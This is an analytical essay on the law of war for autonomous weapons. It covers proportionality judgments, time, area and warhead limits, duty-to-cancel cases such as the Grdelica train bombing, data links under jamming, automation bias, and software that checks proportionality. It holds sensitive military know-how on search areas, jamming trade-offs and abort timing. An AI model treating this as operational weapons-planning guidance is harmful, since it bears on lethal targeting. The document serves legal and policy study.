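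The experiment probably makes real decisions look more arbitrary than they are. Participants read short descriptions alone, whereas a commander has a staff, a lawyer, rules of engagement and a particular battle to think about. The figures in the table also come from a minority of the experts, 66 academics and 99 officers for the headquarters. But the participants had an easier task than a commander who launches a searching weapon, because they knew which target the attack would hit and did not have to forecast who would be nearby. In a delayed strike, commanders would disagree about the facts as well as how to weigh them.

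The results suggest that a commander can avoid most of the range in which experts disagree by keeping deaths from the worst possible strike close to zero. Three-quarters of the officers who named a maximum for the small air base would have accepted at least 20 deaths, so they would have agreed that a strike expected to kill one or two was proportionate. The acceptable number would presumably be lower for a radar truck, which is worth less than an air base.

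The researchers' follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), is more pessimistic. It argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with good character. That approach might help in choosing and educating commanders, but it is of little use to a reviewer deciding whether a particular launch broke the law.

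### What each person needs to learn

No one person is likely to know everything a launch requires. Bruun and colleagues report broad agreement that the duty to take precautions may rest on several people, since people usually plan and decide on an attack together. Each of them needs different training.

Commanders need to learn to question a forecast by asking what the weapon confuses with its target, how many of those things are in the area, how old the information is and what would make the attack no longer worthwhile. Working through the bus example will teach them that "99 per cent accurate" leaves out the most important figure, the number of lookalikes in the area. They also need to practise refusing a launch when the staff cannot answer these questions.

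Operators need to know how the weapon behaves in practice, including under jamming and in bad weather, and how each setting changes what it will strike. Trumbull argues that controls over time, area or warhead reduce the risk only if designers build them in and operators have the training to use them. Operators should also be able to recognise when conditions fall outside those tested, and know whom to tell.

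Legal advisers need to know enough statistics to understand a test report. Otherwise they may approve a weapon based on only 20 trials, or apply a national average to a single district. Advisers must also translate the conditions in the weapon's legal review into terms an operator can apply, such as a list of roads and hours.

Exercises can bring the three together. Persi Paoli and colleagues designed their scenarios partly for training legal advisers and senior decision-makers, and recommend starting with the basic situation and adding complications one at a time. Statman, who often lectures to officers, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the experiment's results fell short as a practical guide but were "a very important educational tool". Officers who see that a colleague would allow seven times as many deaths may start to examine their own reasons. In the same article, the law professor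 Amichai Cohen argues that armies should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it, since no one can agree on a number.

There is little evidence that training improves judgments about proportionality. The closest recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target in a hypothetical military task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

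This result is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. People who choose a military academy may differ from others before their first lesson, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. The study also tested cadets, who are not yet commanders, on identifying a target rather than on weighing civilian deaths against the value of destroying it.

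No published experiment appears to test whether training helps commanders judge a strike hours in advance. Researchers could randomly assign officers to scenario training or ordinary instruction, then ask both groups to forecast who would be near a target at different times and to decide whether to launch. They could score the forecasts against what happened in a simulation or on a real road. Nobody has a correct number of civilian deaths to score the launch decisions against, but researchers could check whether the trained officers agreed more often and gave better reasons.

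## Which limits set before launch keep the judgment valid?

Commanders have less to forecast if they restrict the weapon before launch. If they cannot predict who will be on a road in six hours, they can limit the search to one hour, and if they know too little about a village, they can forbid strikes there. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, treats a weapon's payload, range and duration as sources of risk, and lists geofences, time limits and bans on striking populated areas among the ways to reduce it. These restrictions address different gaps in the commander's knowledge, but all of them sacrifice some military value.

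### Duration

A time limit restricts how far people and vehicles can move, and how much the battle can change, after the commander's last look. The operator can set a timer or load less fuel, and the commander can write an end time into the order. That end time should depend on the mission, such as when the air raid that the strike is meant to protect ends, even if the munition can operate for longer.

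Time also determines how large an area a weapon has to search. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) how the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile worked in the 1980s. Its crew fired it towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If the missile found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A ship making 30 knots (56 kilometres an hour) could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, but within only about 600 after 15 minutes.

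A time limit may end the search before the target shows itself. Suppose the radar's crew switch it on at random, once every two hours on average. A one-hour search then has a 39 per cent chance of catching a transmission, and a six-hour search has a 95 per cent chance. The commander could instead launch up to six one-hour searches in a row, stopping after a hit, and have someone check the area and the state of the battle before each one. The chance of success would again be 95 per cent, but the force would use 2.4 munitions on average instead of one.

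If headquarters calls off the raid early, a timer does not stop the search any sooner.

### Area

An area limit determines which buildings could be near the strike, so staff can concentrate on finding out who lives there. Operators can set it as a geofence, a boundary of map coordinates that the weapon compares with its own position. LOCAAS was an American loitering munition developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly out 70 miles (about 110 kilometres) and search a box of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres).

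The boundary needs a margin because the target can cross it during the final dive. A truck doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 830 metres in a one-minute dive, so if the munition begins its dive when the truck is 500 metres inside the boundary, it may hit the truck outside, perhaps in the village the commander meant to exclude. The commander can move the boundary inward by 830 metres plus the reach of the blast, or engineers can program the munition to break off when its target crosses the line. Both solutions depend on the munition's navigation, so the commander also needs to decide what it should do if jamming makes its position unreliable.

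Excluding an area gives the enemy a refuge. A radar crew that notices munitions never strike in villages will park in one, which also exposes the villagers to other kinds of attack. The exclusion is a small military disadvantage for the attacker if the village's buildings block the radar's view, but a large one if the radar can cover the whole valley from the village square.

### Type of target

Restricting the type of target addresses the risk that an object will stop being a lawful target during the search. Engineers build in this limit by programming the weapon with target profiles for only the permitted types. The ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to military objectives by nature, because their contribution to military action depends least on the circumstances.

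An army might requisition a farmer's lorry to carry soldiers for three hours a day and return it for the other 21. A weapon that strikes the lorry at a random moment in a 24-hour search has only a one-in-eight chance of hitting it while it is a military objective. If the search begins as the soldiers climb aboard and lasts ten minutes, the lorry will probably still be a lawful target at the end. The radar truck, by contrast, is a military objective whether its crew are transmitting, driving or asleep, so the commander can rely on its status for much longer.

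Requisitioned vehicles also have more civilian lookalikes. The ICRC observes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to recognise a military submarine, but a weapon designed to strike soldiers' utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A long search is even less suitable for targeting people, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

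A tank is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and there may be none once its army has surrendered. Limiting the weapon to certain types of target also doesn't protect people standing next to a tank, so the commander has to combine this limit with others. The military drawback is that the weapon can't attack supply lorries or makeshift command posts, and an enemy that moves its missiles on ordinary lorries would largely escape.

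### Number of strikes and size of warhead

A limit on the number of strikes caps the harm from an unforeseen error. If a target profile matches tractors as well as tanks, a munition with one warhead can destroy one tractor, while a drone with 40 can destroy 40. The simplest way to build in the limit is to fit only one warhead. Otherwise, software can count the strikes. The order should also set a total for the whole operation, since 40 single-warhead munitions with the same faulty profile could do as much damage as the drone.

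The distance and time between strikes also matter. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small warheads that each seek out an armoured vehicle within seconds. According to Work, the bomb works best against vehicles grouped within an area of 1,500 by 500 feet (about 460 by 150 metres). A commander who has just studied that area can judge 40 strikes there more easily than two strikes six hours apart.

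The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) is stricter. As the ICRC explains, it exempts a weapon of this kind only if the weapon has fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and able to self-destruct and self-deactivate electronically. The CBU-105 has too many submunitions to qualify. A low cap hinders a defender most against a massed attack, when the defender has to hit many vehicles before they disperse.

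With a smaller warhead, the place and time of the strike are still unknown but matter less. Reducing the danger radius from 30 metres to 10 shrinks the area in danger from about 2,800 square metres to about 310. The crew fit the warhead before launch, so this limit cannot fail in flight as a timer or geofence can. However, a small warhead has to hit almost exactly, and it may damage a large target without destroying it.

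Better guidance has reduced that drawback. According to Work, half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (one kilometre) from their targets, whereas guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. But whoever chooses the warhead cannot control what the target contains. If a missile launcher is hit in a street, the missiles it carries may explode too.

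### Places without civilians

The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This limit removes almost all the civilian harm that a commander would otherwise have to weigh against the military value of a target such as a radar.

CAPTOR, an American naval mine fielded in 1979, came close to meeting this condition. Crews anchored it in deep water, where its sonar listened for submarines, disregarded surface ships, and triggered the release of a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were. A commander's judgment about such a weapon could stay valid for a long time.

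Few places on land are as empty. A force can put barriers around ground it holds, but it usually cannot fence off ground behind enemy lines, and an empty valley may fill with refugees overnight. Without a barrier, a force can only predict that civilians will be absent, so the prediction needs a time limit. Limiting autonomous weapons to areas without civilians also restricts military operations the most, because it would keep the weapons out of every inhabited town, even where the proportionality rule would permit a strike.

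### The American rule on time and area

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of 2023 requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version, as Work quotes it, included the timeframe but not the geographic area.

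The clause sets no maximum duration or search area. A commander who intends a 24-hour search over a city satisfies it if the weapon stops on schedule, even though the law of war, which the directive also requires users to obey, may prohibit the search. The clause therefore helps keep the weapon within the commander's judgment but does not require that judgment to be sound. The directive excludes mines, so the clause does not apply to them.

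In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. Under the clause, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks inside their search area. They would still be within their time and area limits, but the commander weighed an attack on tanks massed in one place, and some may now be hiding in farmyards. The directive also refers to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which would give grounds for stopping if the commander had required that the tanks still be in formation.

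The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update to the directive's 2023 wording within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and for reliable, controllable systems, but does not mention limits on a weapon's search time or area. Anyone relying on the clause should check the version in force.

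### What the law on mines requires

Since 1907, states have regulated weapons that stay active after their users lose control of them. To protect peaceful shipping, a Hague convention that year restricted naval contact mines. Unanchored mines had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines as soon as they broke loose.

Amended Protocol II of 1996 has more detailed rules for mines used on land. Anti-personnel mines that do not destroy and deactivate themselves must lie in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines by aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must have a backup that deactivates it, for example when its battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work.

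The ICRC proposes a similar pair of safeguards for any autonomous weapon that its user cannot supervise and switch off. The weapon would have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup designed to deactivate it once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

These time limits also work well for a weapon that moves. A flying munition has a natural time limit because it comes down when its fuel runs out. Its warhead could still kill whoever finds it, so it needs a way to disarm or destroy itself, preferably away from houses. The closest precedent for area limits is the 1907 rule on anchored mines. A munition that has left its search area, or can no longer determine its position, resembles a mine that has broken loose.

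The rules on marking and monitoring minefields work poorly for munitions that search for their targets. Soldiers can fence and guard a minefield on ground they hold, but they cannot fence 160 square kilometres behind enemy lines, and marking the search area would tell the radar crew where not to transmit. A munition also stays within its area only if its navigation and software work. Without a fence, the commander has to compensate with a shorter search or better knowledge of who is there.

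The history of landmines is a reason not to rely too heavily on such limits. States agreed on a first protocol in 1980, soon found it insufficient and strengthened it in 1996. A year later, a large majority banned anti-personnel mines because they considered even the stronger limits inadequate. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, which gives some support for allowing autonomous weapons to attack military vehicles but not people.

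### Advance control directives

Commanders who choose such limits also need to record them and their reasons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises some of a weapon's future actions and forbids others for a period when nobody can intervene. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

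Before signing the directive, the commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up long, uneventful searches. The directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state who is responsible for what and which records the weapon must keep for later review. During the mission, the weapon would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive.

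For the radar truck, a directive might authorise one strike on one model of radar between noon and two o'clock, inside a mapped area that excludes the village and a margin around it. If the munition reached the time limit or lost track of its position, it would disarm itself and come down in open ground. The directive would also record that the search ends at two because the air raid does. If another officer took over and headquarters cancelled the raid at one, that officer could see at once that the main reason for the strike no longer applied.

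Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also raises doubts. There is plenty of evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. War is no more predictable, and Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

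Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a person, cannot change its mind about what they agreed. The first point is a good reason to keep directives narrow. The second is less reassuring, because a munition that cannot depart from its instructions will also follow them after events have made them wrong. A directive should therefore require the weapon to stop in any situation the directive does not describe, as far as the weapon's sensors can detect one. A munition that senses only radar signals would still not detect a wedding party beside the target truck.

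Devitt offers a method and leaves the legal form and the specific limits to others. Writing a directive also does not improve the information it is based on.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

Armed forces want weapons that can search for a target when its location is unknown. If commanders may use these weapons only briefly, in small areas they have already studied, they might as well find the target first and fire an ordinary missile.

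LOCAAS is the best evidence for this objection. The munition passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. Work says that a data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and created new vulnerabilities.

A commander can loosen one limit if the others are strict enough. CAPTOR had strict limits on target and place, so it could wait a long time. The CBU-105 can strike many vehicles because it does so within seconds, in a small area that someone has chosen. An acceptable search might last hours over empty desert but only ten minutes over farmland.

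Even a short search can do something an ordinary missile cannot. A munition circling over a known stretch of road can strike a radar that transmits for only 30 seconds, which may be too little time for a distant crew to locate the radar and fire. The munition can also protect aircraft without striking anything, if the radar's crew keep the radar off for fear of being hit. A commander planning a one-hour air raid may need the radar off for only that hour.

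Strict limits rule out long searches through inhabited areas for a target that could appear anywhere. Such searches would often fail the every-strike test anyway. The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present goes further and also rules out some lawful attacks. Its supporters can defend it as a safety margin against wrong forecasts, but they should count the loss of those attacks as a real disadvantage.

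Work adds that a demanding policy could backfire by pushing commanders towards unguided, less precise weapons that harm more civilians. The warning is about requiring constant human supervision, and Work's own principles accept limits on time and place, but it is fair to test any limit for the same effect. If the alternative to a two-hour search with a small warhead is an artillery barrage across the farmland, a limit that rules out the munition could leave the villagers worse off. The barrage would also have to satisfy the proportionality rule, and if it could not, the commander would have to find another way to get the aircraft past the radar or call off the raid.

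## What control is possible and required after launch?

If headquarters calls off a raid early or refugees walk into the search area, the strike can be stopped only if someone learns of the change soon enough and has a way to intervene. A timer or a map boundary cannot respond to such changes. The law of war requires attackers to stop some attacks already under way, but it is less clear what it requires when nobody is monitoring the attack.

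### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The duty not to launch a disproportionate attack binds "those who plan or decide upon" it, but Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must cancel one, so the duty to cancel can also bind an operator, a pilot or an officer who has just come on shift, if that person can stop the attack. The ICRC describes this as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, so it applies only where doing so is possible.

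Suppose the munition searching for the radar truck sends back live video that clearly shows the truck parking beside the houses, but the operator isn't watching. To decide whether the danger "becomes apparent", it makes more sense to apply the standard from the Galić case and ask what a reasonable person would have noticed by making reasonable use of the available information. Under that standard, the danger is apparent because the video shows the houses. If somebody had to actually notice the danger, the duty to cancel would not arise here, and an attacker could avoid it by not looking.

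Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, which supports this reading. The ICRC adds that attackers must gather and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. An operator who could easily have watched the video but did not has therefore probably broken the law on either reading.

The ICRC holds that the duty to cancel an attack continues after advance instructions are given, so those instructions are not sufficient precautions by themselves. It also considers technical features such as self-deactivation insufficient by themselves.

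### Must the weapon have a data link?

A data link is a radio or satellite connection that carries sensor readings to the operator and commands to the weapon. No general rule requires a weapon to have one. Armies have long fired shells and missiles that nobody can call back, and the duty to cancel does not ban them.

If a weapon has a communications link, its operator must use the link where feasible. The operator can't switch it off to save effort, but might have good reason to do so if the enemy could trace the signal and shell the operator's position.

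The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. On this view, a commander who chooses a weapon without a communications link cannot use the excuse that nobody could have stopped it. If a different weapon is feasible to use and would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike, the attacker may have to choose it. For the same reason, an attacker may have to choose an autonomous weapon that people can quickly deactivate over one that they cannot.

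The duty to have a link to the weapon is therefore indirect and depends on what else the attacker has available. The ICRC says designers need to let users monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time, but if a design does not allow this, it accepts self-destruction or neutralisation, with a backup.

Much then depends on the meaning of "feasible", which for Schmitt and Thurnher takes into account the survival of the weapon and of the people and equipment supporting it. In their example, a drone could scout the area before an autonomous weapon arrives. The attacker must send the drone if it would measurably improve identification, unless the risk to the drone outweighs that improvement or the drone is needed more elsewhere.

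Suppose a munition without a link has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the radar, while one with a link has only a 70 per cent chance because of jamming. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, the attacker need not choose a human-controlled weapon that makes success less likely. But if the attacker can send a second linked munition whenever the first fails, the chance of success rises to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), and the remaining objection is cost. This assumes that the two flights fail independently, but a jammer that stops the first munition may well stop the second.

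### Why armies want weapons that work alone

In *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (2023), the philosopher Zając defends some uses of autonomous weapons and gives communications problems and the pace of fighting as the two main reasons for deploying them. A weapon that needs a link to its operator is useless where the enemy can break it, and a mobile radar may be gone before a distant operator replies.

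An army that relies on a company's satellites can lose control of its weapons because of the company's decisions as well as enemy action. hartpunkt's *Starlink-Beschränkung zeigt die große Bedeutung von „klassischen“ Datenlinks in der Drohnenkriegsführung* (2026), from a German defence news site, cites media reports that the satellite internet provider Starlink had denied Ukrainian forces certain kinds of access. Russian forces had already lost theirs.

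Eckert (2026) reports in *Autonome Waffen* that the German government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and is pressing internationally for more room for autonomous weapons.

These are good reasons to build weapons that can work alone, but they do not show that a particular attack needs one. An army cannot rely on these reasons if it faces no jamming, has hours to spare and has a linked munition available.

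### The train at Grdelica

Even a link and an operator may not be enough to control a weapon after launch. On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. While the bomb was in flight, a five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge, and the bomb cut one carriage in half. The crew then launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train.

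A committee that reviewed the campaign for the ICTY prosecutor recorded at least ten deaths in its 2000 report. Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, played the cockpit video for reporters and told them that the pilot had been staring at the aim point and saw the train with "less than a second to go", too late to divert the bomb. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000), a German newspaper later reported that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman said that analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to watch.

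Ekkehard Wenz argued in a technical report to the prosecutor's office that the crew had much longer to react and had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee did not accept that the crew meant to hit the train, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout. It also thought that, even on Wenz's figures, the person guiding the bomb had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react. It did not find a sufficient basis for investigating the first strike.

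Amnesty International criticised what happened before the launch. An aircraft could have flown over to check for trains, and the crew might then have waited for the train to cross. That would have been more reliable than hoping to notice it while the bomb was in flight.

The second strike is harder to defend. The crew knew they had hit a train, and had time to circle back and choose a new aim point. Clark said the pilot believed the mission was still to destroy the bridge, and aimed at the end opposite the one the train had come from. Smoke and cloud then hid the bridge, and the train had slid forward. But the bridge was only about 50 metres long by one estimate, so aiming at its far end gave the passengers little protection.

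The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. They also found no information that called for investigating senior officers. Amnesty International concluded that the second strike appeared to have violated Article 57. It argued that the crew should have stopped unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, something NATO had never claimed.

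These conclusions are compatible, because the committee was deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, and an attack can violate the duty to cancel without anyone committing a crime. When the committee discussed the second bomb, it considered recklessness but did not weigh the passengers' lives against the value of the bridge. Amnesty International did address that balance, and its argument is stronger on the duty to cancel.

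Two days later, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo, believing them to be a military convoy. About 70 to 75 people died, most of them apparently refugees. In the ICTY committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11:10, someone expressed doubt about the target at around 12:40, and an order to suspend the attacks followed at about 13:00. The committee credited NATO with stopping once it suspected that civilians were present, although the 20 minutes between the doubt and the order was a long delay if pilots could still bomb during that time.

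In both cases, the best opportunity to stop came between bombs, when a person had to decide whether to release another. An autonomous weapon with several warheads may not pause between strikes. Its designers could add a pause by requiring the operator to approve each further strike, at least where the first explosion is likely to draw rescuers.

### How long it takes to stop a strike

The times below are rough assumptions for an operator watching a video feed from a single guided weapon.

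| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice movement near the target | 1 |
| Recognise a passenger train | 2 |
| Judge whether the harm would be excessive | 3 |
| Give the command to abort | 1 |
| Wait for the command to reach the weapon | 1 |
| Wait for the weapon to steer clear | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** |

On these assumptions, an operator with eight seconds at Grdelica would have been two seconds too late. The crew could have saved time by deciding before launch to divert the bomb if any train appeared. That would have removed the three seconds of weighing and cut the total from ten seconds to seven. The commander would still have made a proportionality judgment, but in advance and about one foreseeable event.

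An operator who calls off a strike also needs somewhere to send the weapon. A propeller-driven munition may be able to climb away and circle, but a falling bomb has to land somewhere, so the crew should choose an empty spot before releasing it.

In ten seconds, a munition diving at 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres, and a bomb gliding at 900 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres. The bomb's camera may not show people clearly from that distance, and by the time it does, the operator may no longer be able to divert it.

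Control after launch also depends on how wide an area the operator watches. A train travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers about 180 metres in eight seconds, so the Grdelica train could have been well outside a picture centred on the bridge while the crew still had time to act. Clark said the pilot was working from a screen of about five inches. A second person who was watching a wider view, and not also steering the bomb, would have had a better chance of seeing the train.

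Supervising several weapons lengthens the delay. Suppose one operator checks four video feeds in turn for three seconds each. Something that appears on a feed just after the operator looks away can go unseen for nine seconds. Adding the ten seconds in the table brings the delay to 19 seconds, during which a slow munition covers 950 metres. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) raises this problem for fighter pilots who command armed drones. A pilot who gets a list of targets in the middle of a fight might overlook a civilian aircraft on it.

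### Trusting the machine too much

Even an operator with enough time may simply accept what the weapon's software suggests, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it, following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The second is a particular danger for someone supervising a weapon in flight, whose task is to notice what the software has missed.

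*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and participants often reversed their decisions when it disagreed. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

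Evidence from experts is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake or expertise in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three others also tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

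Kahn and colleagues found better-calibrated trust among West Point cadets, which fits this pattern. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey in the May 2025 experiment, so it is weak evidence about an operator in the fifth hour of a shift, with seconds to decide and people shooting nearby.

A more accurate weapon can make its operator less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more errors from over-relying on a system when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a weapon proposes the wrong target ten times in 100, and an alert operator catches eight of the ten, so two bad strikes go ahead. If engineers then reduce the errors to two in 100, but the operator stops checking because errors are now so rare, two bad strikes still go ahead.

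Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the airliner down. Operators should therefore be trained to recognize the mistakes a system tends to make, not to overrule it more often. They also need a way to check the scene that does not depend on the same software.

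### When the link fails

A commander has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if it loses contact. If it may strike only after an operator approves, jamming prevents the strike, but if it may strike unless an operator objects, jamming blocks the objection and the strike goes ahead. Both arrangements give a person the final say while the link works, so the difference may not be obvious until the link fails.

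The German parliament's research service considered lost links in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study of human control over autonomous weapons completed in November. Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the section at length. It says that losing the ability to intervene does not automatically end human control, and sets out conditions that others have proposed:

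- The weapon attacks only a specific target that people identified beforehand, not anything that matches a general profile.
- It may act alone only within a very small area and for a very short time after losing contact.
- It reliably deactivates or returns to base if it runs out of time or leaves the area.
- Its behaviour stays predictable if a sensor fails, the enemy interferes or conditions change.

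The study then reaches a looser conclusion, that using a weapon without continuous supervision is conceivable in principle if the weapon's options are limited in time and space, people can predict events in the area with sufficient certainty, and they can establish beforehand, with sufficient probability, that the attack will comply with the law. A Harpy, which looks for any radar in its library, fails the condition about a specific target but could meet the looser test over empty desert.

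According to Wiegold, people currently supervise target selection by the German army's new loitering munitions, although the software does much of the selecting and the operator only confirms the result. If jamming breaks the link, the munition may fly its final approach alone. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, says the munitions raise no control problem if soldiers use them correctly.

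That is plausible if the operator has just looked at the target and the munition is seconds away. It would be much less plausible if the link failed during a search and the munition kept looking for another hour. The commander can set a countdown that restarts whenever an operator checks the picture, and require the munition to break off when it runs out. A limit of 20 seconds would let the munition finish most final approaches but prevent a new search. The countdown should start from the operator's last look, because a radio connection can stay open for hours with nobody at the screen.

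If a weapon breaks off its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can easily defend against it by jamming the link. According to the German study, semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact generally crash or destroy themselves, depending on their programming. An army facing heavy jamming will want a longer countdown, which is easier to justify where few civilians live. But jamming does not reduce the danger to people in a village, so it can't justify letting the weapon attack there on its own.

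Sometimes jamming leaves enough capacity for short messages but not for video. Zając suggests that the weapon could then send its estimate of the civilian harm to a commander, who would decide whether the strike would be proportionate and reply. The commander would have up-to-date knowledge of the battle but would have to rely on the weapon's description of the scene.

### Could the weapon recheck proportionality itself?

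If no message gets through, only the weapon can check the scene again. Zając, who writes about ethics but starts from the legal rule, divides the proportionality judgment into three parts that different people, or a person and a machine, could carry out separately.

| Part of the judgment | What software could do before the strike | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much civilian harm is likely? | Estimate the blast, damage to buildings and deaths | People its sensors cannot detect |
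| How valuable is the military advantage? | Use a value that people set earlier | A cancelled raid or a coming surrender |
| Is the harm excessive? | Compare the estimate with a preset limit | Reasons to change the limit |

Estimating harm is the easiest part of a proportionality assessment to automate. Zając calls it physics rather than ethics, and armies already use software for it. The weapon could also carry a map of power stations, water plants and hospitals to account for the deaths that would follow from damaging them. This should work fairly well because such places rarely move, but people do. A munition that detects only radar signals could use the map to find a house but could not tell whether anyone was home.

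The military advantage is harder to compute because it depends on plans. In Zając's example, a single tank may seem unimportant until it blocks the road chosen for a major offensive. A weapon circling above cannot infer this from the tank's shape. Zając proposes that commanders set a minimum value for destroying that kind of equipment in a given sector and revise it every few days. The weapon would ignore any extra value a tank had in its particular situation, so it would usually underestimate the advantage and strike less often than a person would.

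The minimum can still be too high if the weapon strikes an abandoned tank, or one whose unit is about to surrender, which Zając accepts can happen. The minimum would also be too high if the commander had factored in an air raid that headquarters later cancelled.

Zając thinks only people can decide what is excessive, because they must compare civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. One scholar has proposed classifying each as marginal, moderate or substantial, but people would then disagree about what counts as moderate. Zając does expect reasonable people to agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is usually excessive and that killing one usually is not. People can therefore set a limit on civilian harm that is low enough to avoid most disputes, much like the ceiling Schmitt and Thurnher proposed.

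Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further and outline a system that would assess all three parts. It would list the strikes open to the weapon, predict the possible results of each and their probabilities, and score every result for harm and for advantage. It would learn the scoring from examples that people had labelled. It would then average the scores, weighted by probability, and allow a strike only if

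expected harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ p,

where p is the highest ratio that is not excessive.

Suppose the strike on the radar truck has an expected harm of 1.5 and an advantage of 4, and the limit p is 0.5. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.375, so the strike passes. If headquarters has cancelled the raid, the true advantage may be only 1, which would make the ratio 1.5, three times the limit. A munition that has not received this update still calculates 0.375. The strike also passes wrongly if the raid is still on but the munition has failed to detect people indoors and the true harm is 3, because the correct ratio is then 0.75.

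Averaging is less worrying here than for a search over a wide area. The weapon has found its target, so harmless strikes in fields don't offset a deadly one in a town. The training labels are a bigger problem. Software trained on the answers of the officers in Statman and colleagues' experiment would produce one number without resolving the officers' wide disagreement.

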